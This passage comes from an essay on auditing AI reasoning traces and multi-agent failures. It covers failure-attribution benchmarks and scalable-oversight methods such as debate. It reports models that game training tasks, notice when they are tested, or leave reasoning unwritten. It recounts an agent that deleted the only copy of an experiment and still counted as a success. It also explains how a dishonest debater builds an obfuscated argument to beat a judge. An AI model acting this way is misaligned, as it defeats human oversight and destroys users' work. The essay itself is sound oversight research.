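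A typical trace from OpenReasoning-32B takes a person 18 minutes to read once, while one from Gemma-3-12B takes about two, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token and Brysbaert's average reading speed of 238 words a minute. The loan officer with ten minutes for each file could read only the second in full. She could have a monitor select passages from the longer trace, but she would then depend on its selection.

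Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue that readable reasoning is valuable even though it is incomplete. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often write in their reasoning that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Reading traces has also helped researchers find broken tests and cases where a model had detected that it was being tested. But a trace with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

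They also call this opportunity fragile, because rewarding only answers may cause drift and developers might adopt new designs in which models reason in lists of numbers instead of words. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

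Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding models for readable reasoning could make traces less faithful, because a model might learn to write tidier reasoning without changing how it reaches its answers. For the same reason, they make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the full reasoning. Users could report problems they noticed, but companies might then come under pressure to train models to write reasoning that only looks safe.

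## Systems with many stages and many agents

When a single model writes a trace, everything it wrote is at least in one text and in order. In a system of several agents, which may also use tools such as a web browser, each agent sees only part of the work. To understand how the system reached its result, a reader has to work out what information each agent had when it acted.

### How a wrong unit becomes a decision

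Suppose the bank uses five agents to decide on loans. An applicant takes home 1,200 every two weeks, which comes to 2,600 a month. The bank again caps repayments at 30% of take-home pay, so she can afford 780 a month, and the loan she wants costs 500. In this invented run, the first agent misreads her payslip:

| Stage | Task | What the agent passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the payslip | Take-home pay: 1,200 a month |
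| 2 | Work out her limit | She can repay up to 360 a month |
| 3 | Compare the loan with the limit | The loan costs 500 a month, 140 over her limit |
| 4 | Check the file | The sums are correct |
| 5 | Write the decision | Refuse, because the repayments are too high for her income |

Every figure after stage 1 follows correctly from the one before (30% of 1,200 is 360). The 1,200 doesn't look odd either, because many people earn that much a month. The second agent receives this figure without the payslip. By stage 5 the figure has disappeared, and the last agent receives a verdict without it.

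Parallel work and shared memory make such a run harder to reconstruct. Suppose a sixth agent reads the applicant's bank statements while the others work and saves a note, "deposits of 2,600 a month", in a file that all the agents share. If it saves the note just after the checker has read the file, the checker never sees it. Someone who opens the file later will find the right income and wonder why the checker ignored it.

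Similar mistakes happen in real systems. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, describe a travel-planning system in which one agent mistook nightly prices for the total cost of a two-night stay. The mistake went uncorrected through planning and verification, even though the system corrected a different error in the same budget. They collected 1,140 failed runs, and in half of them at least 48 more steps followed the original mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

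Agents often fail to notice their own mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. A step was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This may be partly because agents make many separate mistakes on hard tasks, but a wrong result also causes errors in later steps that use it.

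Even a successful result can hide a serious mistake. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, so the run counted as a success.

### Choosing a step to blame

*Failure attribution* means using the complete log of a failed run to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. Developers need to know this before they can fix the system. Under the *counterfactual* test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an agent's step counts as the cause if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step.

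Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the same run with the action at step *t* corrected and later actions adjusted to match. The mistake at step *t* is a *decisive error* if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

In the loan run, stage 1 passes this test. If the first agent had recorded the pay correctly, the others would have found a limit of 780 and granted the loan. But stage 4 passes too if the checker could have opened the payslip, since a careful check would have caught the mistake. When several steps pass, Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earliest, so they would blame stage 1.

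Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. They think a system can still recover from a mistake if a later agent is assigned to catch it, so they would blame the checker. The bank could sensibly repair either stage, but a program that names stage 1 would be correct under only one of the two definitions.

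The test also depends on what would have happened if the pay had been correct. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so a rerun with that correction might still fail for another reason.

### The first measurements

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failure logs. Of these, 126 came from systems that an algorithm had assembled. The other 58, according to *StepFinder* (2026), came from Magentic-One, a team of agents that researchers had designed by hand. Three experts divided up the logs and recorded the agent and step responsible for each failure, along with the reason. They discussed the 15–30% of answers they were unsure about until they agreed, then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

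The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time, but still only in 14.2% of cases. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in a run, and picking any of its steps gives the right name. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the exact step was close to zero.

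Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, asked what kinds of failure occur. They studied 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. This classification is called MAST. Human experts applied it consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model then helped to label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems:

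| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats steps or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information that another needs |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | A checker accepts a wrong answer |

These shares come from systems that ran on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so they may not describe newer systems. MAST also leaves out many practical problems, including conflicts over shared memory. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub had no matching type in MAST. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the MAST traces for one type of memory conflict and found none, because the traces record conversations and tool use but not how agents read and change shared data.

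The *TRAIL* benchmark tests whether a model can both locate and classify each error in a trace. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces with 841 errors, almost six per trace. They grouped the errors under reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. Bad formatting and failure to follow instructions made up nearly 42% of the errors. People needed about two hours per trace to label the errors and verify the labels.

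Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested, got both the location and the kind right for 18% of errors in research tasks and 5% in programming tasks. The programming traces were too long for three of the models to process.

### Scores in 2026

Models have become much better at Who&When. The table compares GPT-4o's best results in 2025 with those of a newer method from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5. Neither model had access to the correct answer to the original task.

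| Systems | Right agent, 2025 | Right agent, 2026 | Right step, 2025 | Right step, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by an algorithm | 51% | 71% | 17% | 55% |
| Designed by hand | 53% | 64% | 9% | 29% |

Most of the improvement in finding the right step seems to come from the change of model rather than the change of method. Opus 5 found the right step in 42% of the first group and 26% of the second when it read one step at a time, as GPT-4o had done. GPT-4o found it in 15% and 9%.

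Scores are still low on longer runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' runs averaged 156 steps, and their best method found the exact step in 24.1% of them. They used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash for this comparison, so a stronger model might do better. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best scores for finding the first mistake were 26.8% in programming and 32.3% in computer use. A much smaller model they trained for this task did better than all six, so task-specific training may matter more here than general ability.

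Scores for naming the agent at fault can also make a method look better than it is. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method named the right agent in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would have scored 40.3%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns of a similar problem with identifying the step where a mistake occurred, because a program can score higher by learning where in a log the labelled mistakes tend to be.

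### Whether a complete log is enough

Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In the loan run, such a log wouldn't show whether the checker had the payslip. Chen and colleagues recorded both inputs and outputs for 220 failed runs. With these complete logs, their method found the right step in 30% of runs, up from 17% with outputs alone, and the right agent in 66%, up from 54%. Even when it could also rerun the system from suspicious steps, it found the right step in only 33% of runs.

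*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a log matter for tracing a failure to its source. In its artificial runs, an agent chose the wrong record and the consequences appeared several steps later. With full logs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol traced 97.2% of these faults to the right step. When the logs contained only basic fields that common logging standards cover, all five models tested still detected nearly every failure, but none traced more than 0.5% of them to the right step. The most important information was what each agent had decided, and without it every model scored zero for finding the right step.

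The same five models found only 9.6–24.3% of the right steps in real failures from Chen and colleagues' collection. Zhu and Pu had shortened long inputs to 3,000 characters, which may have removed some evidence. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, on a benchmark with both kinds, a simple program that read each turn separately matched GPT-4.1 only because it did better on the planted errors.

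Some logs don't contain enough information to identify a fault's origin. Zhu and Pu also made pairs of runs with different faults but identical visible logs, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named an origin every time, and Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time. When the researchers told the models to rule out other origins first, Opus 5 stopped naming one, but the other two still did.

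### Length, interaction and unclear causes

Long runs usually involve harder tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from length. Accuracy fell with length in Who&When and TRAIL, but neither study compared long and short versions of the same task. Chen and colleagues' results for Magentic-One suggest that a mistake's position matters too. Their method found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. An early mistake may show no effect until much later, when many other steps could also explain the failure.

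Having several agents does not seem to add much difficulty by itself. Chen and colleagues included SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software, and found the right step in 30% of its failed runs, compared with 31% for each of two multi-agent systems. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different. But a single agent also depends on its earlier results and can carry a wrong unit from one step to the next, just as five agents can.

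Unclear causation is a large part of the problem, and experts often disagree about which step to blame. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16% were marked by all three experts, and 56% were marked by just one. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with starting by writing code. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' study, two people who labelled the same run chose the same step 40.3% of the time. That makes their best method's score of 24.1% look less poor, although experts later resolved the disagreements and removed unclear cases.

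When In and colleagues gave credit for several plausible answers, the best single model scored 0.44 on hand-designed systems, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the steps and random guessing scores 0.13. So they go too far in concluding that models do badly on older tests because those tests accept only one answer, not because the models lack ability.

Rahman and colleagues got more consistent labels by asking a narrower question. They asked for the first step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any solution. Two people usually chose the same step (an agreement score of 0.73), but none of the six leading models found it in even a third of the programming or computer-use runs. In the loan run, that step is stage 1, but the bank might still prefer to fix the checker because it could also catch other agents' mistakes.

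## Dividing a process into parts that can be checked

The bank's five loan agents already divide the work, but a fortnightly wage was still treated as monthly because the second agent never saw the payslip. Dividing a process helps a reader if the parts affect each other only through a small amount of stated information that includes everything the next part depends on.

### Where to make the cuts

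In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat spreads through a room within hours but takes days to spread through the building. We can therefore predict a cubicle's temperature this afternoon while ignoring the other rooms, and predict its temperature next week using only the average temperature of each room.

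Near-decomposability can save a reviewer a lot of work. A process with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs to check, just as a list of 1,000 rules does. The table shows what happens if we sort the steps into equal modules and treat each pair of modules as one link:

| Division | Pairs of steps within modules | Pairs of modules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 499,500 | 0 | 499,500 |
| 20 modules of 50 steps | 24,500 | 190 | 24,690 |
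| 100 modules of 10 steps | 4,500 | 4,950 | 9,450 |
| 500 modules of 2 steps | 500 | 124,750 | 125,250 |

Dividing the process into 20 modules cuts the reviewer's work to about a twentieth if she can skip the 475,000 pairs of steps that fall in different modules. She can skip them only if modules affect each other solely through their *interfaces*, the information they openly pass to one another. If every module could read and change the same file, she would have to check all those pairs too. Making the modules very small doesn't help much, because most of the complexity moves into the links between them.

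Programmers face the same choice when they divide up a program. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) argued that the obvious approach of following the order of the work, with one module for each box in a flowchart, is almost always a mistake. He advised programmers to list the difficult decisions that are likely to change, and to hide each one inside its own module. His example was a program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. If the modules follow the order of the work, they all depend on how the computer stores the lines, so a change in storage means rewriting every module. If one module handles storage and the others get text through it, only that module has to change. NEOMYCIN separated strategy from medical facts in this way, whereas DEC planned to divide XCON's rules by product.

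The bank's five agents follow a flowchart. Three of them rely on the pay being monthly, but none is responsible for checking this. Under Parnas's approach, one module would contain all the information about how employers report wages, and would give the others a monthly figure along with the payslip it came from. That module could still misread a payslip, but a checker would know to look for the mistake there.

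### Splitting a question into smaller ones

*Factored cognition* applies the same idea to reasoning. It is the hypothesis that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones that they can answer without seeing the whole problem. Suppose we want to know whether the bank was right to refuse a loan:

1. **Split the question.** How much does the applicant take home each month? How much may she repay under the bank's cap? How much would the loan cost her?
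2. **Answer the parts.** Anyone who finds a part too hard splits it again.
3. **Combine the answers.** If the loan costs more than she may repay, the refusal was right.
4. **Check each junction.** Would these answers, if true, settle the question above them? Here they would not, because nobody has asked whether she is already repaying another loan.

If every question is split into five, four times over, the tree has 625 small questions at the bottom and 156 larger ones above them. One person would find this tedious, but 781 people could each handle one question, and none would need to look at more than that question and its five parts.

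Paying 781 people for every question is impractical, so AI researchers proposed training models to do the work. Beth Barnes explained this method, *iterated amplification*, on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on a larger question and gives parts of it to the model. Developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, which amounts to imitating a tree two levels deep. Each further round adds a level without increasing the person's own work.

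The final model is supposed to give the answer that the whole tree would have given, but it doesn't write out the tree. To check the answer, a reader has to ask the model for the branches and trust that they match its reasons for the answer.

OpenAI tried a simple version on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Books of several hundred thousand words needed about three levels of summary. The researchers also showed the model its summaries of earlier passages to give it some context for later ones.

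People could judge each piece of this work without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same kind of feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. A reader who doubted a fact in the final summary could also trace it through the tree of summaries to the original passage. But the summaries matched human-written ones in quality for only about 5% of books, and they often left out important details or missed the broader context.

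Later models can read an entire book at once, so they no longer need the tree, but it still helps a person who hasn't read the book.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared three methods on four question-answering tasks to test whether splitting a question makes a model's reasoning more faithful. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned freely. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the rest. Factored decomposition gave the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate answers, and chain-of-thought decomposition ranked second on both measures.

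This trade-off makes sense, because a model that isn't given the main question can't adjust its answer to a subquestion to fit a conclusion it already leans towards, but it also can't use helpful context. The researchers tested only one model, so the size of the effect may differ in others. They hoped that training would eventually give both accuracy and faithfulness. Since then, developers have mostly built reasoning models that work through a problem in one long text rather than dividing it into separate subquestions.

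### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each step to a separate agent. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models that had tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but failed completely as the number grew.

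In the new system, each agent received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Every agent used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning. For each step, the system kept collecting answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because they usually came from confused reasoning.

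We can calculate how much the voting helps. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. If the winning answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If agents get each step right with probability *p* = 0.99 and there is no voting, even a 1,000-step run will almost certainly contain an error. At the same accuracy, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing the million-step puzzle, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. The agents' actual error rate was nearer to one in 1,000, at which a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance, and the system made every move correctly.

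Voting works only if the agents don't all make the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, agents got some steps wrong much more often than expected by chance, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. If most agents had gotten a step wrong, the system would have failed no matter how many votes it collected.

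The researchers had supplied the strategy at the start, so the reliability of the steps did not give anyone an understanding of the solution. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Someone who knows this rule could check any of the million moves, but could read all of them without learning why the rule works.

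A different division of the puzzle does explain the solution. To move 20 disks, the solver moves the top 19 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the 19 back on top of it. The same method moves the 19, and so on down to one disk. This division has only three parts, and between them we need to know only where the 19 disks are. It also explains why each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one.

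Meyerson and colleagues similarly distinguish *insight*, coming up with a strategy, from *execution*, carrying it out. They tested only execution. They have also built a version in which agents propose and vote on ways to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They argue that narrow tasks make agents easier to audit. This is true of each agent, but an auditor would also need to examine the strategy, since an agent that moves one piece correctly may be helping carry out a bad plan.

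### One false claim among a thousand

Anyone who knows the rule can tell whether a move in the Hanoi puzzle is right. Dividing a process into parts is far less useful when people know that some part is wrong but can't tell which.

Researchers ran into this problem while testing *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The debaters break their claims into smaller ones and follow a single disputed branch until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this matters because a model may reach its answer by a short calculation, while the version that people can judge is too long for even the model to write out.

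In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people acted as the debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, one with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

Suppose a shop applies for a loan and claims that all 1,024 of its invoices are genuine. A critic knows that exactly one is fake, but not which. The shop splits its claim into two smaller claims, that the first 512 invoices are genuine and that the last 512 are. The critic has to challenge one half and can only guess which. After ten such splits, the judge looks at a single invoice. It is genuine 1,023 times out of 1,024, so the shop almost always wins.

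Each invoice is 99.9% likely to be genuine, so none looks suspicious enough to reject, yet the shop's claim is certainly false. If the judge had time to examine 100 random invoices, she would have about a 10% chance of finding the fake. She would have to examine 922 to have a 90% chance.

Suppose another shop has 1,024 genuine invoices, and a dishonest critic insists that one is fake but can't say which. The judge sees almost exactly the same debate. If she believes critics who can't point to a flaw, honest people with long arguments will lose, but if she doesn't, dishonest people with long arguments will win.

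The first critic might have evidence to show the judge, such as a tax return that doesn't match the invoices. The problem arises when the critic has good reasons but can't convey them to the judge. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can claim that there are no factors below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims look equally plausible. To know which claim to attack, the honest debater would have to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them.

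They also showed how to build such an argument for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. So exactly one assertion is false, and each looks equally likely to be the false one. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, as with the invoices.

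Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. An experienced physicist might distrust such an argument because it approaches the problem awkwardly, but that intuition comes from solving hundreds of problems and is hard to justify to a judge without that experience. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so we don't know how often these arguments would work against them. Honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any one of many places could ruin them too. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater on it.

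They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if checking random branches would reveal a flaw. This works if the argument is small enough, or if it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Suppose the shop's claim would be false only if at least 256 of the 1,024 invoices were fake. If the claim were false, checking ten random invoices would have at least a 94% chance of finding a fake.

The same problem affects iterated amplification. A tree may contain questions that the model can't answer reliably, and we can't always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding the whole tree.

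### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate between two AI systems. The *prover* makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. The *estimator* acts as the critic, but instead of having to find the flaw, it estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and together. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The two systems repeat the process on that claim, and continue until a person judges the last one.

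The prover earns points for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors. It also does better at the start if the estimator gives its main claim a high probability. In the fake invoice example, the estimator gives the main claim a very low probability. When the shop, acting as the prover, splits the invoices into two halves, the estimator gives each half a 50% chance of being entirely genuine and rules out both being genuine. The shop doesn't know where the fake is either, so it has no better than an even chance of being right about the error and gains nothing by making the flaw hard to find.

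Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average score low without using much more computing power than the prover. To prove that an honest prover does well, they also had to assume that the prover can answer all the smaller questions correctly and that the division is *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. A division is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part changes with probability at most ε.

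Suppose a claim holds if most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. But a claim that fails if any one of 1,024 invoices is fake has ρ = 1,024. The protocol can't distinguish an honest argument of this kind from a dishonest one, and it tends to reject unstable arguments, so it gives the honest shop little help.

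This is a serious limitation for anyone who hoped to use debate to check long arguments that one bad step can ruin, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The proof also assumes that the person's final judgments are correct, and that training leads the estimator to respond as well as it can to whatever strategy the prover adopts. The prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time, because the estimator has to consider every combination of answers. Going from five parts to ten multiplies the theoretical limit on the amount of computing the estimator needs by about 65,000. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

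The original main theorem was also wrong, because its definition of stability didn't support the proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-wrote the July 2026 version.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler procedure that works for the same kinds of problem and extends the guarantee to every individual question. The first debater splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The second can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case the first debater loses, or pick a part at random to examine further.

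The main example is a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. If the claim is false but the first debater says that 66 papers support it, at least 17 of those 66 do not, so checking one of them at random has about a 26% chance of finding an error. If the debater says that only 50 do, as few as one may be miscounted, and the chance may be as low as 2%.

These differences multiply as the debate goes deeper. If every claim rests on 99 others and the debate goes down three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4 at each level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 300 debates raise that to 99%. With ρ = 50, the guaranteed chance for one debate is only 1 in 125,000. Li and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can do much better if its only information about human judgment comes from people's answers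 to questions. Obfuscated arguments therefore remain a problem for fragile chains of reasoning, and any solution would need more information about the claims or about how people judge them.

Training models to debate in this way is also difficult. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) to hold prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the smaller claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

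Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, and say that scale isn't the only cause. Their evidence is too limited to establish this, because all their models were small and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. They also used shallow debates and didn't measure obfuscation. They acknowledge that their results don't refute the method.

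Stronger models do better in other forms of debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on code, logic and maths problems, debate helped weaker AI judges more than a single adviser did, as long as the judge was capable enough. This happened, for example, when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. But a judge can do well on such problems without being able to detect obfuscated arguments.

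### Problems that division can't solve

Some tasks may have no useful division. Simon's near-decomposability assumes that the parts affect each other weakly, and *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linear causes are a problem for this view. If an effect grows out of proportion to its cause, a small influence from another part can't safely be ignored. A detective story is similarly hard to divide, because a remark in chapter 2 may become important only in chapter 30. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into small enough steps, or would take too much computing power to break down.

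The division itself can also be wrong. In the loan example, every answer could be correct and the conclusion still wrong, because nobody had asked about the applicant's other loan. Checking the answers more carefully wouldn't help. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters exploited this by making true statements that together gave a misleading impression. The researchers added a question to each round about which side's answer was better given everything both sides had said, so that the honest debater could challenge how the statements fitted together. This still requires someone to notice that something is missing.

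People who check the parts can also miss problems with the whole. Wu and colleagues published several summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. One, by a model trained only to imitate human summaries, mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is or why she matters. The best summary by their more fully trained model begins with the 2008 election and leaves out Obama's childhood, marriage and early career, all of which the best human summary covers. A reader who wonders about Laura can trace her back through the tree of summaries to the original passage, but a reader has no reason to look for the missing childhood without already knowing that the book describes it.

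## Shortening a process without misrepresenting it

The summary of Obama's memoir left out his childhood without any sign of a gap. Every way of shortening a process leaves something out, but some make it much easier to tell what is missing.

### Four ways to shorten a trace

Suppose the bank's program decides whether to grant a loan and also sets an application fee, which every applicant pays. This invented trace has ten steps:

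1. She takes home 2,600 a month.
2. The cap is 30% of take-home pay, so she may repay 780 a month.
3. She is 41 years old.
4. She already repays 200 a month on a car loan.
5. That leaves 580 a month.
6. Check the cap: 30% of 2,600 is 780.
7. The new loan would cost 500 a month.
8. 500 is less than 580, so grant the loan.
9. She has been a customer for six years.
10. Customers of five years or more pay half the 100 fee, so charge 50.

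*Pruning* removes steps that don't affect the result. Step 3 looks up her age, which no other step uses, and step 6 repeats step 2, so we can drop both and still reach the same decision and fee. But an auditor who suspects age discrimination would want to know that the program looked up her age, and the pruned trace leaves that out.

*Slicing* keeps only the steps that affect the answer to one question. Programmers use it to find bugs, starting from a suspicious value and working backwards through everything that affected it. If the applicant asks how the bank set her fee, the slice is steps 9 and 10, while a question about the loan needs steps 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Each slice contains every step needed to answer one question but is no help with any other. A slice of one run also leaves out what would have happened to someone else, such as a customer of four years.

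*Abstraction* replaces groups of steps with a higher-level description. Here the trace might become "She can afford 580 a month. The loan costs 500, so grant it. She pays the reduced fee of 50." This shows how the parts fit together, but not where the 580 came from. If her car loan really costs 300 a month, she can afford only 480 and the bank should refuse the new loan, but nothing in the shorter version looks wrong.

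A *prose summary* might read: "We approved your loan because you can comfortably afford it, and we reduced your fee because you are a loyal customer." This version is the easiest to read but the hardest to check, because it has no numbers. No step supports the word "comfortably", and she would have only 80 a month to spare under the cap. Pruning and slicing can mislead only by leaving things out, but a summary can also add unsupported claims.

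Researchers apply some of these operations to language models' reasoning. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to train models to prune their own reasoning. On one school maths problem, the original model kept restating quantities and rechecking simple sums, while the trained model reached the same answer more directly. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) uses abstraction. A language model reads a trace one block at a time and replaces each block with its most important conclusion, including any essential equations or numbers.

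### When 95% agreement is misleading

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which a short account gives the same output as the original process. If *f* is the process and *g* is the short account, then over *N* cases

fidelity = (number of cases *x* with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *N*

Suppose the bank sums up its 4,000 rules as "We grant a loan if the repayments are within 30% of take-home pay", and tests this account on 1,000 past applications:

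| Applicants | Number | Cases in which the account matches the program | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 940 | 938 | 99.8% |
| Self-employed | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The account leaves out a rule that refuses self-employed people who can't show two years of financial records. As a result, it is almost perfect for employees but wrong for four out of five self-employed applicants, which the overall figure of 95% doesn't show. The bank could find the problem by looking at what the 50 mismatches have in common.

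A high fidelity score may also mean little if most cases have the same outcome. If the bank grants 95% of applications, the account "We grant every loan" has a fidelity of 95%, although it is wrong about every refusal.

Fidelity measures outputs, so an account can score well without containing any of the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) compared how well models answered questions when they received a full reasoning trace or only part of one. With the final line alone, the share of exactly right answers was within 2.0 percentage points of the full-trace result. Removing only the final line lowered the share by 2.9 to 8.5 points. The final line was a good substitute for the trace if the only goal was the right answer, but a reader couldn't use it to check how the model reached that answer.

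Formal proofs are easier to shorten safely because a computer can check that the new version still proves the theorem. This happened in November 2026 with a shortened version of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Finding the sentences that matter

In a rule program, we can tell which steps are unnecessary because we know which steps use which results. We can remove redundant tests from a path in a decision tree for the same reason. A language model's trace doesn't record these dependencies, since any earlier sentence might influence what the model writes next.

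Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, estimated the importance of each sentence by experiment:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning.
3. Compare their final answers with those from continuations that include the original sentence.

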